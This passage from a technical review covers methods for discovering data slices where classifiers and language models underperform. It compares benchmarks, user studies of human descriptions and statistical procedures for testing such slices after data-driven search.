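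Every method except Spotlight also found fewer of the narrower slices, which are defined by more features. Each extra feature roughly halves the number of drawings that fit the definition. All the methods had trouble with slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture.

In the COCO experiments that checked these effects, the planting did not always work. The team kept a classifier only if the share of target objects it recognised was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each planted slice than outside it, and 25 of 90 classifiers failed that test. Planting narrow slices failed more often when the team tried to plant several at once, which made it hard to separate the effects of number and narrowness. The team therefore trained new sets of classifiers in which only one of the two varied. Discovery rates generally fell as either the number or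 the narrowness of the slices increased. Domino did better than PlaneSpot on classifiers with one broad failure, while PlaneSpot did better on those with several. A user choosing between them would therefore need a rough idea of how many failures the model has before running the search meant to find them.

Many misses happen because a search puts two planted slices, A and B, into one group. If half of the group comes from A and half from B, it belongs to neither under the 80% rule, although the model does badly on every image in it. A person looking through such a group sees two themes and may not recognise either.

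The team sorted the images in the slices that each method missed in SpotCheck by what had happened to them.

| Method | In no returned group | In a group that belongs to the slice | In a group that merges planted slices | In a group with too many ordinary images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlaneSpot | 0% | 0% | 57% | 42% |
| Spotlight | 13% | 46% | 33% | 4% |
| Domino | 0% | 38% | 36% | 24% |
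| Barlow | 2% | 15% | 39% | 44% |

For Spotlight and Domino, a large share of these images was in a suitable group, but the method had not collected enough of the slice to reach 80%. To see whether the embedding or the clustering caused the merging, the team looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten classifiers with the most merging. In eight of them, the planted slices were easy to tell apart by eye, so the clustering step had merged slices that the embedding kept separate.

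### Settings tuned on known answers

These discovery rates depend on well-chosen settings. Before the main experiment, Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 other classifiers with planted slices. Spotlight's discovery rate was 0.88 when the minimum group size was 1% or 2% of the data, but 0.49 at 0.5% and 0.48 at 4%. The 1% and 2% settings had the same average rate, but each did better on slices of a different narrowness. PlaneSpot's rate rose from 0.57 to 0.95 when the search gave a little weight to the model's confidence.

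Barlow found fewer of the planted slices when its decision trees were small enough to read easily. It found only 7% with the three-level trees that its designers chose, and 48% with eleven-level trees, which few people could follow.

Someone who searches an ordinary model for failures has no planted slices to tune on and has to rely on default settings or trial and error. The published rates are therefore closer to what a method can achieve when well tuned than to what a first attempt will achieve.

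### Which embedding to search

The two benchmarks lead to opposite conclusions about whether to search the classifier's own activations or an embedding from another network. Eyuboglu and colleagues kept Domino's clustering fixed and changed the embedding. With trained classifiers of photographs, mean precision-at-10 was nearly 15 points higher using CLIP's embedding than using the classifier's own activations. BiT, a network trained on images without text, did as well as CLIP, so training on text does not explain CLIP's advantage there.

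Training embeddings on text as well as the data itself seemed to matter more with simulated classifiers. On photographs, CLIP scored 0.57, against about 0.48 for BiT and about 0.34 for a network with random weights. On chest X-rays, an embedding trained on images and radiology reports scored 0.77, against 0.70 for BiT. On EEG recordings, adding the doctors' reports raised the score from 0.53 to 0.70. The random network's score suggests that a search can partly succeed using only the labels and predictions.

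In SpotCheck, when Plumb and colleagues replaced CLIP with the classifier's own activations, Domino's discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80 and its false discovery rate fell from 0.07 to 0.02. They suggest this is partly because CLIP learned from web images, which resemble COCO photographs much more than SpotCheck's drawings of striped squares.

How the failures are planted probably matters too. In SpotCheck, all the training images in a slice have the wrong label, so the network can fit its training data only by learning to recognise the slice. Its activations should therefore separate the slice from everything else. When a network does badly on a subclass because it was trained on few examples, training doesn't push it to represent that subclass separately. This explanation is consistent with Domino's benchmark, where the disadvantage of using the classifier's own activations was much smaller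 for correlated slices. In those slices, the network has to represent the misleading cue to rely on it.

COCO combines photographs with wrong labels, but it does not settle the question. On COCO, PlaneSpot and Spotlight both search the classifier's activations, yet one did better than Domino and the other did much worse. Users rarely know the cause of a failure in advance, and most searches take seconds or minutes, so it is sensible to try both kinds of embedding.

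### A benchmark for text

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) extended this kind of testing to text with a benchmark called DEIM. It covers nine tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a comment is toxic, and three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA). The team also introduced Edisa, a search method that resembles Domino but replaces the true label with the difference between that label and the model's confidences.

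In one test, each method uses labelled texts to learn where a model tends to fail, then flags unlabelled texts that the model is likely to get wrong. The table gives the share of flagged texts that the model did get wrong, averaged over the nine tasks.

| Language model | Edisa | Domino | Least confident predictions | Random texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 63% | 51% | 51% | 31% |
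| RoBERTa | 57% | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| ELECTRA | 51% | 38% | 47% | 18% |

Domino did no better than a list of the lowest-confidence predictions, which requires no search. The test is somewhat unfair to Domino, whose slices normally depend on the true labels. The averages are also rough. For ELECTRA on the grammar task, Edisa flagged only six sentences, but that result counts as much as others based on hundreds of texts.

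Another test comes closer to planting a failure, but uses mistakes the models really made. The team collected misclassified texts with one known feature, such as negation, a reflexive pronoun or a mention of Muslims, and mixed them with randomly chosen texts. A good search should gather the texts with the feature into error slices. Edisa recovered 59% of these texts on average and Domino 54%, both with precision of about 19%. The two methods were close overall, but Domino had the better combined score on toxic comments about gender and race.

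The precision figures are puzzling because, as Hua and colleagues describe the mixture, about half the texts should be targets, so even a random selection would have a precision near 50%. The comparison between the methods is therefore safer to use than the figures themselves.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Yu and colleagues ran four methods on Domino's benchmark and reported precision-at-10 for each kind of slice.

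| Method | Correlated | Rare | Mislabelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCSD | 0.474 | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Domino | 0.362 | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Spotlight | 0.323 | 0.287 | 0.432 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.261 | 0.181 | 0.294 |

PlaneSpot, the best method in SpotCheck, came last. The benchmarks plant failures differently, which may explain much of this reversal. PlaneSpot relies on the classifier's activations, and it trailed Domino by 34 points on rare slices but only 10 on correlated ones.

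The CB-SLICE experiments by Konforti and colleagues included ordinary neural networks as well as the concept bottleneck models that CB-SLICE requires. For each known weak slice, the team measured how much of the best-matching group came from that slice, both among the group's top ten images and across the whole group. On the bird photographs, 53% of the top ten in Domino's groups came from the known slices, but only 5% of the full groups did. On the handwritten digits, the figures were 44% and 14%. Someone looking at the top ten images might well guess the slice's theme, but the model's accuracy on the full group would be almost useless for estimating its accuracy on the slice.

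Spotlight did very badly in the same experiments. On the ordinary networks, its precision-at-10 ranged from 0 on the digits to 0.25 on CelebA, although it had found 79% of the planted slices in SpotCheck. Konforti and colleagues suggest that high loss alone does not distinguish one kind of failure from another.

Domino, PlaneSpot, Edisa, MCSD and CB-SLICE each did best in the main comparison run by their own developers. This can happen without any unfairness, because people design a method and its test with the same idea of the problem in mind. But it means that a small lead in any one of these comparisons is a poor reason to choose a method.

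### A blind search that found an accurate group

A search can also meet its own success criterion without finding a failure. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) tested a search on Waterbirds, a dataset of images that combine cut-out birds with land or water backgrounds. Most training images show birds on the matching background, so classifiers tend to do badly on the others. The search could use the bird labels and a CLIP-based score for how watery an image looks, but Mansouri withheld the true background and group labels until the end. Mansouri ran the search on one part of the data, fixed the result and measured it once on another.

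The classifiers averaged 76.3% accuracy, with 57.3% on the worst known group. Their accuracy was 98.8% on the slice the search found. About 97% of that slice was land birds on land, the easiest combination.

The search was not looking for errors. It looked for images where little evidence about the bird remained after allowing for the background. In simplified form, it sought a low value of

$$F = \min_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(1-p)\,(z - ab)^2\,\right],$$

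where $p$ is the model's predicted probability, $z$ is its score for the type of bird and $b$ is the background score. A low value can mean that the background score accounts for most of the bird score, but it can also mean that the model is confident. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 when $p$ is 0.6 and only 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99.

Confidence may explain the whole result. When Mansouri replaced the background score with a random direction, the search found a slice with nearly the same $F$, and 94% of it was again land birds on land. Simply selecting high-loss images produced a set that barely overlapped with the slice and was mostly land birds on water.

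Classifiers can be accurate on a slice and still depend on the background. In a separate experiment with other classifiers, Mansouri pasted water birds from water scenes onto new backgrounds. Accuracy was 93.2% on other water backgrounds and 40.6% on land. Nobody has tested the slice from the blind search in this way, so it is unknown whether accuracy on that slice depends on the background too. The slice's accuracy alone is enough to show that the blind search failed to find a weak slice. The sealed group labels also showed what the slice consisted of and how badly the classifiers did on the worst known group.

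### How planted failures differ from natural ones

Planted failures let researchers count how many a method misses, but PlaneSpot's discovery rate of 0.48 on COCO may not hold for the failures in ordinary models. Plumb and colleagues say they do not know whether failures planted with wrong labels resemble natural ones. SpotCheck's failures should be easier to find, because the training labels in each planted slice are entirely wrong and the model gets almost every example in it wrong. Few natural slices have such labels, and few models with high overall accuracy fail so completely on a slice. Domino's benchmark is more realistic in that it imitates several causes of failure and accepts gaps of ten points.

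Other differences make the tests too harsh. A classifier trained on photographs also has natural weak slices, which can take the planted slice's place among the groups a search returns, and the search gets no credit for finding them. The planted slice may also differ from the set of inputs on which the model actually fails. If a model does badly on zebras only because it fails on zebras in tall grass, a search that returns exactly those images could be scored as missing the zebra slice.

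Natural failures often seem hard to find. Plumb and colleagues used PlaneSpot's maps to examine failures that earlier studies had reported in models trained on real photographs. Several were visible on the maps, but many appeared as a tiny cluster, a scatter of outliers or an odd shape that a standard clustering algorithm would be unlikely to return. Some were spread over several places. For example, in one model that did badly on ties without people, cats wearing ties formed a separate cluster. Others had no clear edge. For baseball gloves with people away from a baseball field, the model's confidence fell gradually from the surrounding images to the ones on which it did badly.

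## Studies of people using the search results

Benchmarks with planted failures score the group of images that a search returns. In practice, someone then has to look at the group and say what kind of image the model fails on, and that description can be wrong even if the search worked as designed. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such descriptions are correct.

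### How the study worked

The team trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO photographs, without planting any failures. They then ran Domino and PlaneSpot on photographs of five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They counted a photograph as an error if the model missed the object. Each method returned four slices per object, or 20 in all. For comparison, the team made 20 more groups by picking errors at random, as a developer might when browsing the model's mistakes.

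The 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate-level course in machine learning or computer vision, or had worked in the field. Each student saw 12 of the 60 groups, four from each source, without knowing which source a group came from. Three students saw each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

For each group, a student saw the 20 top-ranked images, with the errors outlined in red, and described in writing one kind of photograph on which the model seemed to do badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The student also marked which of the 20 images matched the description and rated how hard the group was to describe.

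### What counted as correct

A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on photographs matching it was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on photographs of the object in general.

COCO does not record which photographs show broccoli on pizza, so the researchers had to find them. For each description, they used CLIP to rank the photographs of the object by similarity to the description, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted, without knowing which method had produced the description. They found at least 15 photographs for about three-quarters of the descriptions and dropped the rest. The photographs came from the same test set that the methods had searched, so the check shows whether a description holds beyond the 20 images on the screen, but not whether it holds for data from elsewhere.

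CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first, and these are usually easier to recognise. The model recognised the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues therefore used the closest 100 to measure the model's general accuracy on an object, so that both sides of the comparison would have a similar bias. A description of broccoli photographs then counted as correct if the model's accuracy on them was below 68%. The threshold would have been 38% if they had used all broccoli photographs.

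The team also repeated the analysis by comparing each description with all photographs of the object. Another version did the same but ranked the photographs by how much better they matched the description than the object's plain name. The table gives the share of correct descriptions.

| Analysis | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
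| Compared with all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Same comparison, different ranking | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

Domino came first and random errors last in all three. In the main analysis, only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant, and it stayed significant when the researchers varied the required gap from 10 to 40 points. PlaneSpot, which the four researchers had developed themselves, had a significant lead over random errors only at 30 points.

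The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the percentages, because the overall share of correct descriptions ranged from 37% to 68% depending on how the team found and compared the photographs. The team also calculated the published standard errors, about 7 points for Domino, as if the descriptions were independent, but each student wrote 12 of them and three students described each group.

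The 35% for random errors is also hard to interpret. Even without seeing any errors, anyone might guess that small or half-hidden objects are hard to detect, and the study had no comparison group of students who guessed without seeing errors.

### Coherence does not make a description correct

The students found the search results easier to describe than random errors. On average, their descriptions matched 12.9 of the 20 images for Domino and 12.8 for PlaneSpot, compared with 8.8 for random errors. The two search methods did equally well on this measure of coherence, but 73% of the descriptions were correct for one method and 49% for the other, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

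The same was true of individual descriptions. For descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the rank correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was at most 0.08 in all three analyses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 59% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of these slices.

A weak relationship could still exist, because with fewer than 100 descriptions, a true correlation of 0.2 could easily produce a result this close to zero. Measurement error would also make any relationship look weaker, since an accuracy near 50% measured on 15 photographs has a margin of error of about 25 points. But the result does rule out using coherence as a stand-in for correctness, which many earlier evaluations did.

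The earlier example of zebras with people, from Plumb and colleagues, shows how a coherent slice can mislead. Every image in the slice shows a zebra with a person and is misclassified, yet the model is right on 90% of all photographs of zebras with people. If its accuracy on all zebra photographs is 85%, it does better than usual when people are present.

A group's coherence depends only on the images the search returned, but whether its description is correct also depends on the images left out. Search methods look for groups with many errors, so they tend to leave out the correctly classified images that would show the description is wrong. A company that acted on this description might pay for more photographs of zebras with people and gain very little.

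The remedy is to write the description first, then collect every labelled image that fits it, including those the model got right, and measure accuracy on all of them. Yang and colleagues' SemSlicer automates the collecting for text. If there are too many images to check, a random sample is enough, but the top results of an image search are not random. When Johnson and colleagues compared two ways of ranking photographs for five descriptions, the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was 47% with one ranking and 30% with the other. Anyone who tests many descriptions on the same data also has to allow for the model scoring low on some of them by chance.

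### Different readers see different themes

All three students gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different.

These figures probably overstate the agreement. Two annotators judged which descriptions meant the same thing, and the team counted a pair as equivalent if either said so. Both annotators said so for only 26 of the 48 pairs counted.

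Some of the disagreement may come from slices that contain more than one theme. In the SpotCheck experiments, searches often merged separate failures into one group. Participants in a pilot study could describe a slice however they liked, and they often joined two groups, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". In the main study, participants had to describe a single theme, which is what the search methods are supposed to return, so they had to choose when a slice contained two.

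Disagreement can be useful if a team tests every description. It is a bigger problem when one developer looks at a slice alone, since a colleague might have reached a different conclusion from the same images.

### How far the results apply

The missing descriptions could have distorted the comparison, because the team dropped about 17 of the 60 for Domino and only 9 of the 60 for random errors. In the worst case for Domino, all of its dropped descriptions were wrong and all of those for random errors were right. Domino would then have about 52% correct and random errors 45%, so Domino would still come first but lose most of its lead. With the alternative ranking of photographs, the team could keep 89% of the descriptions and Domino still came first, which is somewhat reassuring.

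Dropping descriptions with fewer than 15 matching photographs also makes the study less informative about rare failures. These descriptions may refer to unusual situations, where a developer is least likely to think of a weakness without a search.

The participants were students looking at everyday photographs. COCO's objects are meant to be recognisable to a four-year-old, so they needed little subject knowledge. A radiologist looking at X-rays might notice features that a student would miss, but might also be quick to see a familiar medical explanation in a mixed group of images. The study does not show which effect would be stronger.

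The display may have made the task harder than necessary. Students saw a fixed set of 20 images and could not look up others. Several wrote that they would have liked to, including one who wanted to check how good the description was. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also look for counterevidence, meaning images that fit the description but that the model classifies correctly.

### Studies that did not check the answers

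Most other user studies have tested whether people can interpret the results or like the tool. Singla and colleagues gave Barlow to 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft in one-hour sessions. Each participant examined its decision trees for two groups of ImageNet images. All 14 could describe the features for at least one group, and ten could do so for both. The researchers chose the first group because crowdworkers had found its features easy to describe.

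The practitioners also judged whether the model should be using each feature. One thought a feature for seat belts was really detecting hair, and another thought the model recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or against clean backgrounds. Collecting more data was the most popular remedy. In a survey at the end, they were generally enthusiastic about the tool.

Nobody tested these conclusions, for instance by measuring the model's accuracy on seat belts with and without hair in the picture. Barlow does avoid part of the zebra problem, because each branch of its tree includes correctly classified images as well as errors, so the error rate describes all the images on that branch. That rate applies to "seat belts without hair" only if the feature really detects hair.

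A separate study with 312 crowdworkers has the same gap. The workers described 1,200 visualised features, and for more than 800 of them the average ratings for confidence and ease of understanding were above 3 out of 5. These ratings show that people could come up with descriptions, but not that the descriptions were correct.

Newer tools have not necessarily been tested more strictly. Chen and colleagues asked four practitioners to choose between HiBug2 and its predecessor, HiBug, on coherence, coverage, insight and overall experience. All four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion. But "insight" partly meant whether a slice matched the failures that participants expected, so a tool could get a better rating by confirming what they already believed.

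*VISLIX* (2025) lets users edit slices and create their own. In one case study, experts examined a model that detects cars. They noticed that the errors in one slice occurred mainly at an airport, and one expert found cars that the model had detected but the human labeller had missed. Another expert searched for cars in snowy weather and adjusted the slice until it contained five false alarms and eight missed cars. On this slice, the model found 27% of the cars and 38% of its detections were correct, which implies three correct detections.

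The expert concluded that snow cover, branches and poor visibility can affect the model. That is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence about snow in general, because the expert could see the errors while setting the boundary of the slice. Measuring the model on all the snowy scenes in the data would be a fairer test.

### Testing ideas during the search

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that starts with a description instead of a slice. The user types a phrase such as "stop sign", and the tool uses CLIP to fetch matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images from the web. The user marks some of the tested model's answers as right or wrong, and the tool looks for more pictures like the failures.

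It does this by searching with a vector that lies between the phrase and the failures:

$$q = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}\,q_{\text{images}} + \frac{\sin(\lambda\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}\,q_{\text{phrase}}.$$

Here $q_{\text{images}}$ combines the embeddings of up to three pictures the user has marked, preferably failures, and $\alpha$ is the angle between the two vectors. The tool picks $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1. It searches for the phrase alone when $\lambda$ is 1, and for pictures like the marked ones when $\lambda$ is 0. The language model GPT-3 also suggests new phrases based on those that have produced many failures.

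Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field. Each tested a strong classifier, object detector or captioning model for two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, once with the full tool and once with a plain CLIP search. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with the plain search. Twelve of the 40 found at least two distinct weaknesses with the full tool, compared with one using the plain search. Participants found, for example, that the classifier tended to report a microwave when the image showed a kitchen countertop, and that Google's commercial detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow.

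These counts don't measure how often the model fails on a topic, because the tool is designed to steer the search towards failures. The team therefore ran a second test on new pictures. They took 30 AdaVision topics, mostly from the user sessions, covering six ImageNet classes, and 30 captions from each of two automatic versions of Domino. For each topic or caption, they searched LAION-5B using only its text and checked the first 50 pictures that fitted, leaving out any that AdaVision users had already seen.

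| Source of the description | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, first captioning method | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, second captioning method | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

On average, the AdaVision topics would meet the 20-point standard of Johnson and colleagues, and Domino's captions would not. Domino's figures also exclude the captions that made no sense or did not mention the class, which were 62% of the first set and 33% of the second. One of the sensible captions, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", described a coherent group, but the stronger classifier, ViT-H/14, failed on only 10% of new pictures that fitted it, an example of the zebra problem in a real model.

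Domino did much better in the student study, perhaps because people wrote the descriptions there and the searches had more errors to search through. ImageNet has 50 validation images of brooms, so a classifier with 90% accuracy makes about five mistakes on them, too few to form several slices. The comparison also favours AdaVision because its users had explored the same web collection that supplied the new pictures. For two of the six classes, one of the researchers ran the session.

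Retraining ViT-H/14 on 20 pictures from each topic gave further evidence that the topics captured real weaknesses. Its accuracy on new Google Images pictures of those topics rose from 76.7% to 90.6%. Training on the same number of ordinary pictures of the same classes raised it to 82.9%. Accuracy on 19 contrasting topics, such as kitchens that do contain a microwave, did not fall.

### Applying a description to new cases

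A correct description of a model's failures helps users only if they can tell which inputs it applies to. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), participants learned descriptions of a language model's failure patterns and then predicted which exam questions it would get wrong. Teaching made their predictions more accurate in 10 subjects and less accurate in 4, possibly because some descriptions were harder to match to particular questions.

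## What theory and statistics allow one to conclude

A search for weak slices compares many groups of inputs and reports the one with the lowest accuracy. That group can look weak by chance even if the model has no weakness. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every kind of input, and a tester randomly splits 10,000 held-out examples into 200 groups of 50. The groups average 5 errors each, but the worst typically has 11 or 12, an apparent accuracy of 76% to 78%.

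If a classifier's true accuracy is 90%, a group of 50 inputs chosen in advance has a 0.94% chance of containing 11 or more errors. The chance that at least one of 200 such groups does is $1 - 0.9906^{200}$, or about 85%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for 39 correct answers out of 50 runs from 64% to 88%, which excludes the true 90%. The interval is valid for a group chosen before anyone looks at the errors, but not for the worst of 200.

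Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. According to *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026), which studies groups of patients in clinical trials, its size depends on how close the groups are to one another. Choosing a group that is clearly worse than the others adds almost no bias, because that group would come last in almost any sample. When several groups are nearly tied, the exaggeration is about as large as the estimate's sampling error. Near-ties are probably common in a search through embeddings, which covers a huge number of overlapping regions.

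### Fresh data and stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is to split the held-out data. The tester searches one part for a slice, writes down what defines it, and measures the model's accuracy on the members of the slice in the other part. The ordinary confidence interval is then valid, because the second part played no role in choosing the slice. But a tester who adjusts the slice after seeing the result on the second part needs new data to test the adjusted slice.

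Another remedy is to leave the data unsplit and require stronger evidence. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of groups. With 200 groups and a 5% limit, a result must have a probability below 0.025% of arising by chance, which requires at least 15 errors in 50 examples. If the classifier's true accuracy on a group were 75%, it would make that many errors only about a quarter of the time. If the tester had chosen that group in advance and tested it on 50 new examples, 10 errors would be enough, and the classifier would make at least that many 84% of the time.

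The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among those reported, instead of the chance of making any mistake at all. It sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $r$ for which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{q\,r}{L},$$

and reports the first $r$ findings. With four p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.50 and a limit $q$ of 10%, it reports three findings. Bonferroni at the same level reports one.

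A permutation test can supply the p-values. It keeps each example's result fixed, shuffles slice membership among the examples, and recalculates the difference in error rates. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. The test assumes that if the slice were irrelevant, every arrangement of the errors would be equally likely. That assumption fails if, for example, many of the images come from the same few patients.

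### JANUS: comparing patterns with shuffled decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) combines shuffling with separate data in a procedure called JANUS. It checks a list of yes/no properties, such as whether an input is long, and the tester must fix the list before looking at the errors. JANUS uses about half of the examples for discovery and the rest as a holdout set.

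For each property, JANUS compares the error rates on examples with and without it. It then creates decoys by picking properties at random and shuffling their yes/no values among the examples. A decoy covers as many examples as the original property but is unrelated to the errors, so the decoys' differences in error rate show how large a difference chance alone can produce.

JANUS applies a single threshold $\tau$ to all the differences. If $R(\tau)$ of the $L$ properties and $D(\tau)$ of the $K$ decoys reach it, the estimated share of false findings is

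$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,\,R(\tau))}.$$

Suppose 6 of 10 properties and 8 of 200 decoys reach the threshold. Since 4% of the decoys reach it, we would expect about 0.4 of the 10 properties to do so by chance, so the estimated share of chance findings among the 6 is 0.4/6, or 7%. JANUS picks the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It then reports a property only if the difference on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

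The team tested a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but the procedure requires only a record of which answers were wrong, so it applies equally to classifiers. In a controlled test, the model had to find a project's renewal code in a document of linked tables. Some questions required one lookup, and others required a chain of three. The model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly, and JANUS confirmed six of the ten listed properties.

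| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Difference, discovery set | Difference, holdout set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 points | +48 points |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, distracting rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, distracting rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
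| Long chain, tables turned into running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The first five rows describe one weakness, because all of them involve long chains. The researchers added these to make the task harder, so the test only confirms that JANUS can recover a large effect they had introduced themselves. Even then, the choice of split mattered. When the team repeated the analysis with 200 random splits of the same answers, long chains alone passed every time, but the combination of long chains, indirect questions and distracting rows passed only 132 times.

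JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested on two public benchmarks, and none passed even the discovery stage. It tested 7 on MuSiQue, where each question needs facts from several paragraphs, and 41 on part of LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents. The model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue and 56 of 115 on LongBench. SliceLine, the search method for tables, found groups in the same data with error rates of up to 57% on MuSiQue and 93% on LongBench.

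In an additional analysis of LongBench, the error rate was 36 points lower for examples with a high density of entity phrases (roughly, names) than for the others. This difference had a p-value of 0.008 when tested alone, but 0.28 after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the 34 properties on the list. On the holdout set, the difference shrank to 5 points.

The model may still perform unevenly on these benchmarks despite the lack of findings. Repantis and colleagues tested what JANUS could detect by simulating data in which one property raised the error rate. With samples as small as theirs, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points in fewer than 10% of simulations. To be confirmed in 80% of simulations, the true difference had to be about 36 to 37 points with the sample sizes of the controlled test and MuSiQue, and about 46 to 47 points with LongBench's. The simulated property applied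 to about half of the examples, and the effect of a rarer property would be harder to confirm.

The decoys offered no advantage over established tests. Benjamini–Hochberg with permutation p-values and the same 10% limit confirmed the same six properties and also found nothing on the benchmarks. It also raised false alarms less often. When the LongBench errors were shuffled to remove any real pattern, it confirmed at least one property in 1.4% of runs, compared with 8.5% for JANUS.

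The small number of decoys explains much of this. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, each decoy above the threshold counts as 0.41 of a false finding, so a single property can pass only if it scores higher than every decoy. Among 41 meaningless properties, one will quite often do so by chance. In a paired experiment, using 1,000 decoys cut the rate of false confirmations from 8.4% to 3.7%. A tester with a fixed list of properties therefore has little reason to prefer decoys to the standard test.

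### Testing every combination of attributes

JANUS checks a short list that somebody has written, while *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun et al., 2025) searches all combinations of attributes in a table, such as "female and married", for groups on which a classifier's AUC is unusually low. To save time, it calculates the most extreme score that any narrower version of a group could reach, and skips those versions if that score is not extreme enough to enter the list of results.

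A very small group can have an AUC of 0 just because one sick and one healthy patient are ranked in the wrong order, so SubROC can give more weight to groups that are large and contain similar numbers of both classes. This weighting also helps it skip groups, because the class counts limit how large a balanced subgroup can be. If a group has only three positive cases, for example, no balanced subgroup inside it can have more than six members.

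SubROC tests its findings on separate validation data. For each group, it draws 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance, and the p-value is the share of subsets on which the classifier does at least as badly. It then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid however the groups overlap.

The method assumes that the relevant attributes are columns in the table and that the validation data represent the population of interest. It is also limited by the number of random subsets. With 100 candidate groups and a 5% limit, the strongest finding needs a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass on its own, which is too small to estimate from a thousand subsets. A group that looks worse than all of them gets an estimated p-value of 0 and passes, although its true p-value could be 0.001 or more.

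### Chiseling: shrinking a region without looking inside

Splitting the data uses half of the examples only to find the slice and the other half only to test it. In *Chiseling*, Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025) propose a procedure that uses the data more efficiently. The analyst starts with a region that covers all possible inputs and repeatedly cuts parts of it away. Each cut reveals the results for the examples now outside the region, and the analyst can use these results, with any algorithm, to choose the next cut.

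The analyst chooses each cut without seeing the results for the examples still inside the region. Those examples therefore behave like a fresh random sample from the region, even though the data determined its shape. At each stage, the analyst can test whether the average result inside the region exceeds a chosen cutoff, with the false-alarm probabilities allowed across all tests adding up to at most $\alpha$. The procedure stops at the first test that succeeds and returns nothing if none does.

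To look for weak slices, a tester could record each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0, and set the cutoff at, say, a 10% error rate. The probability of returning a region $R$ whose true error rate is no higher than the cutoff is then limited:

$$P\big(\text{error rate}(R) \le \text{cutoff}\big) \le \alpha.$$

For right-or-wrong outcomes, this guarantee holds at any sample size, assuming only that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution. The region is defined by the inputs alone, so it includes inputs the model gets right as well as those it gets wrong. This avoids the problem in the earlier example of zebras with people.

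Cheng and colleagues designed the procedure mainly to find patients or other people who benefit from a treatment, and tested it on simulations and a survey experiment. They suggest ways to build interpretable regions, but the procedure does not guarantee that a person can name what the inputs in the region have in common. If a neural network draws the region, its inputs might have no describable theme.

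### Guarantees for all groups at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate bounds that hold simultaneously for every group in a large family. A tester can therefore choose any of these groups after seeing the results, and the bound for that group is still valid.

The method uses the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the held-out data, with replacement. It records the largest change in any group's estimated performance and repeats the process hundreds of times. The 95th percentile of these largest changes gives a margin of error that holds for all groups at once with about 95% confidence. Because all the groups are measured on the same redrawn data, the margin accounts for their overlap.

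The estimates for tiny groups vary so much that they would dominate the maximum, so the method scales the movements by group size. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, the margin for a group that makes up 1% of the data is five times as wide as that for a group that makes up 25%. Below a chosen minimum size, such as 1%, the margin grows much faster, quadrupling each time the group's size halves.

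The theorem behind these bounds assumes independent held-out examples from one distribution, a bounded measure of error, and a family of groups with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the family can divide in every possible way. It is finite for groups defined by intervals or flat boundaries. The guarantee also becomes exact only as the sample grows. In simulations with 100 to 1,600 examples, bounds with a nominal confidence of 90% held for all groups in 81% to 91% of trials.

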